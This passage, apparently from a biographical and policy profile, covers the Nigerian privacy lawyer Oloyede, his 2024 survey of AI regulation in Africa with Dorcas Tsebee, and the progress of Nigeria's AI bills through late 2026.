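His other expert role is in a privacy working group at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST's working groups help develop voluntary guidance. Some are open to any volunteer, so his membership does not necessarily mean that NIST selected him. The profiles do not name the group or describe his contributions.

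He also has a part in the CLI in Kigali, where his work is mainly on AI policy.

### Fellowships and professional recognition

"Fellow" has more than one meaning in his biography. He is a Fellow of Information Privacy at the IAPP, the privacy association whose courses Tech Hive teaches. This is a professional title rather than a research post, and the IAPP gives it to people who hold more than one of its certificates and have enough experience in the field.

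Oloyede's longest-running affiliation is his research fellowship at the African Academic Network on Internet Policy. It appears in profiles from his time at Famsville to September 2023, but none of them lists a publication from it. PrivCon Nigeria also lists a fellowship at Tilburg's Access to Justice Tech Design Lab but doesn't describe the work.

PrivCon Nigeria's profile also says that Who's Who Legal, a directory that ranks lawyers partly on the opinions of clients and other lawyers, named him a national leader on data. The ranking would be useful independent evidence of his reputation, but the profile gives no year for it, and the International Bar Association's profile does not mention it.

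## What part has he played in African AI policy?

Oloyede has worked on AI policy mainly as a researcher and adviser. His fullest publication on the subject is *State of AI Regulation in Africa* (2024), a survey he wrote with Dorcas Tsebee. Tech Hive published it jointly with the Center for Law and Innovation (CLI), the Rwandan centre where he is a director.

The PAL Magazine also credits him with contributing to policy outside Africa, but does not name any law or government. There is no sign that he drafted any country's AI policy.

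### The Center for Law and Innovation

The CLI is one of two branches of the Certa Foundation, a non-profit in Kigali. The Rwandan law firm Certa Law set up the foundation to formalise its work for the public good, according to Chambers' *Firm Profile*.

In April 2023, the CLI was a new initiative to prepare Rwandan lawyers for deals and lawsuits involving new technology (The New Times, 2023). Felix Manzi, its director at the time, said that foreign investors in robotics, for example, would go to Kenya if they found no skilled lawyers in Rwanda. By March 2024, the centre described its mission as pan-African and its work as training lawyers, supporting startups and doing legal research.

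PrivCon Nigeria lists Oloyede as an associate director of the centre, and The PAL Magazine lists him as a director. Both profiles are undated, but the magazine's is probably later because it also describes him as leading Tech Hive's AI governance team, a role missing from the PrivCon biography. Neither profile gives his start date or duties, so the joint survey is the clearest evidence of his work there. Because he has a senior role in both organisations, the CLI's name on the survey's cover is not an outside endorsement of Tech Hive's research.

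In March 2026, the foundation signed an agreement with Smart Africa, an alliance of 42 African states, to support policymakers and regulators and do research for them. Neither TechAfrica News' *Smart Africa Signs MoU with Certa Foundation* (2026) nor CIO Africa's *Smart Africa, Certa Foundation Sign MoU* mentions Oloyede or the CLI.

### What the survey counted

Tsebee and Oloyede counted strategies and policies as AI regulation, as well as laws, so a country could appear in their survey without having any rule that binds companies. Their figures are for March 2024.

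| Measure | Countries, out of 55 |
|---|---|
| Data protection law | 37 |
| Data protection authority | 29 |
| Task force or expert body on AI | 15 |
| National AI strategy | 5 (Algeria, Benin, Ghana, Mauritius, Senegal) |
| National AI policy | 1 (Rwanda) |
| AI statute | 0 |

The number of strategies was debatable even then. Tsebee and Oloyede leave Egypt off the list, though they mention that its national AI council helps to carry out "the AI strategy". They include Ghana, apparently because its strategy had gone through a final validation exercise in October 2022.

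Some African countries already had binding rules on AI without an AI statute. Mauritius had required AI-based financial advisers to hold a licence since 2021, and Nigeria's securities regulator required such advisers to register. Morocco announced a seven-month moratorium on facial recognition in 2019 and later extended it to the end of 2020. In 2023, Senegal's data protection authority refused to let a company use facial recognition to monitor its employees.

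Tsebee and Oloyede concluded that data protection authorities were becoming "proxy regulators" of AI. The authorities had some legal basis for this role, since 33 of the 37 statutes included a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. But because of the word "solely", a lender that has an employee sign off each automated refusal could argue that the right does not apply.

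### Whether to regulate at all

Tsebee and Oloyede describe three positions on AI regulation. Some want rules immediately, to secure the benefits of AI and limit its risks. Others would build the necessary infrastructure before regulating. A third group warns against passing a law for every new technology, because existing laws on data protection, discrimination, consumer rights, competition and intellectual property already cover many of the risks. Tsebee and Oloyede cite a 2011 Tilburg Law School paper by Ronald Leenes for this last view.

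They favour "some form of regulation", arguing that companies and public authorities were already using AI, often without adequate safeguards or any prior assessment of the harm it might do. They also think AI could repeat harms from Africa's past if nobody governs it properly.

This answers the third group better than the second. Someone who wants infrastructure first could accept that AI does harm and still think a poor country should spend on electricity, data and training before paying for a regulator. The survey contains some support for that view. Mauritius had an AI strategy from 2018, but between 2016 and 2022 its data protection authority could not get approval for crucial posts, including data protection officers and a legal executive. Staff who left were not replaced, and the budget was too small.

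The natural reply is that AI is arriving anyway. A bank can rent a foreign credit-scoring system long before its country has its own data centres, and its customers need protection from the day it starts using the system. Tsebee and Oloyede provide the evidence for this reply but don't state it explicitly.

### What they recommended

They want regulators to enforce existing rules and fill gaps with amendments or secondary rules before legislatures pass new laws. For example, a human rights commission could act against a biased algorithm under the constitutional ban on discrimination. Oloyede had argued much the same about loan apps in his thesis the year before.

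This seems to conflict with their list of obstacles, which includes the inadequacy of existing laws on algorithmic bias. The two claims are compatible if the older laws let a regulator act but provide no test for what counts as bias in a computer system. Secondary rules could then supply the test.

For new rules, they prefer principle-based regulation, which sets aims and leaves room in how to meet them. A prescriptive rule might require banks to check their credit models every six months with a particular statistical method. A principle-based rule would require them to treat applicants fairly and be able to prove it, which would still make sense after that method became outdated.

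But principles need skilled people to interpret them, and Tsebee and Oloyede list limited judicial capacity and a shortage of trained staff among Africa's problems. A small authority can easily check whether a bank has filed a test result, but it will struggle to argue with the bank's lawyers about what fairness means. The sector-specific rules that Tsebee and Oloyede prefer help a little, because a financial regulator already understands lending.

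Some of their other proposals would put more work on regulators:

- impact assessments, in which an organisation works out what harm a system could do
- red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave, as a legal requirement
- African standards bodies similar to NIST, the US agency, to develop tests suited to local conditions
- sandboxes, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision
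- safe harbours, which would let developers use sensitive data to look for bias

The last of these deals with the problem that a developer who cannot record people's ethnicity has no direct way to check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently.

They also suggest co-regulation, which combines industry standards with formal law. This could save an under-resourced authority some work, but it would also let companies help write their own rules, and a weak authority would struggle to resist their influence.

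Tsebee and Oloyede put existing law first but do not otherwise rank their ten recommendations or estimate the costs. That makes the list hard to use for a government that can afford only two or three.

Tech Hive published a second edition on 1 April 2025, which updates the analysis and expands the recommendations, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *State of AI Regulation in Africa* (2025). Its opening summary lists funding, capacity and access to data among the obstacles to AI, while the first edition's summary named only infrastructure, governance and regulation. The first edition discussed most of the added obstacles later in the text, so this looks like a change of emphasis. The firm's page for the new edition names no authors, and it is unclear whether Oloyede and Tsebee wrote it.

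### Nigeria in late 2026

Nigeria is a good place to test these ideas because its legislators have been proposing AI laws since 2021, though none of the bills appears to have become law. The government published a national AI strategy in 2024, but it does not bind companies.

The National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill has come closest, though it is largely about giving electronic contracts and signatures the same legal force as paper ones. Victoria Adaramola, a Tech Hive analyst who contributed to the 2024 survey, explains its AI provisions in *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, an article for the IAPP, the privacy association. The bill would make NITDA, the information technology agency, the main regulator of AI in government and business. It would require AI systems to be fair, transparent, secure and open to human oversight, and developers to manage risks in proportion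 to the possible harm.

NITDA would write the detailed rules, considering factors such as how severe the harm could be and whether it could be reversed. The agency could audit companies, suspend systems that posed an imminent risk, and impose fines of up to 10 million naira (about $7,300) or 2% of a company's annual revenue in Nigeria.

Much of this resembles what Tsebee and Oloyede recommended. The bill sets broad principles and leaves the detail to secondary rules. It also creates a sandbox, and the text from Nigeria's National Assembly has separate sections on supervising participants and removing them. This is weak evidence of influence, since these ideas were common in AI policy well before 2024. The bill differs from their recommendations by relying on one lead regulator, whereas they favoured rules for each sector.

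In July 2026 Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate's technology committee, told an AI summit in Lagos that the bill was at its third reading and would pass within weeks, but there is no sign that it has. According to THISDAYLIVE's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026), Salisu also said that the bill sorts AI systems into four or five categories with different requirements. Adaramola found no risk classification in it. Legislators amended the bill again in 2026, so Salisu and Adaramola may have been describing different versions.

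Other Nigerian bills are much further from the survey's advice. One would create a council with the power to approve or restrict Nigerian and imported AI products, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria's AI bill proposes mandatory registration and licensing for developers and users* (2025). A startup would need permission before offering a product, which is nearly the opposite of setting aims and letting companies decide how to meet them.

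The Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill, which Adaramola also analyses, would make foreign companies store Nigerian users' data in Nigeria. Those that trained AI models on Nigerian data would pay 2% of their Nigerian revenue into a development fund. Tsebee and Oloyede had called such storage rules a significant obstacle to AI, because developers need to move data across borders. But they also wanted AI rules to promote local content, which is one of the bill's aims.

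In May 2026, with the bills still pending, the government launched GovGuide Nigeria, an AI voice and text assistant that helps people use public services in English, Hausa, Igbo and other languages. allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026) lists Meta, which also funds Tech Hive's Legal Basis Project, among the organisations that built it.

### Are the existing laws enough?

The NDPA, Nigeria's data protection statute, is the most relevant existing law. It gives people a right to object to automated decisions. Godwin Agaba Ochube therefore overstates its limits in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), which argues that the Act controls what happens to data but not what AI systems do with it, and so largely does not cover profiling and biased results. But Adetokunbo Abiola, who mentions the right to object in allAfrica's *Nigeria's AI Ambitions Vs. the Regulatory Void* (2026), says that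 people cannot enforce it in practice when AI harms them.

Abiola's examples partly support Oloyede's approach. Some Nigerian clinics used AI diagnostic tools that their makers had registered as "wellness" apps, not as medical devices. Abiola cites research that links errors by such tools to 186 preventable deaths. The Nigerian agency that already registers medical devices could have dealt with this by classifying the tools correctly, without an AI statute.

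An automated fraud check froze the bank account of Angela Olusola, a 46-year-old trader and mother of three, for two or three days. She could not buy food, pay for transport or restock her business. A right to object would have come too late to help her much. She needed the bank to test its system on customers like her before using it, and Abiola finds no Nigerian rule that requires this.

NITDA has drafted a code of practice on AI that could fill part of the gap, but had not finalized it by the end of October 2026. It is probably the code that Tsebee and Oloyede reported the agency was planning in early 2024. Their survey's call for mandatory testing and impact assessments covers Olusola's case better than Oloyede's argument about loan apps does.
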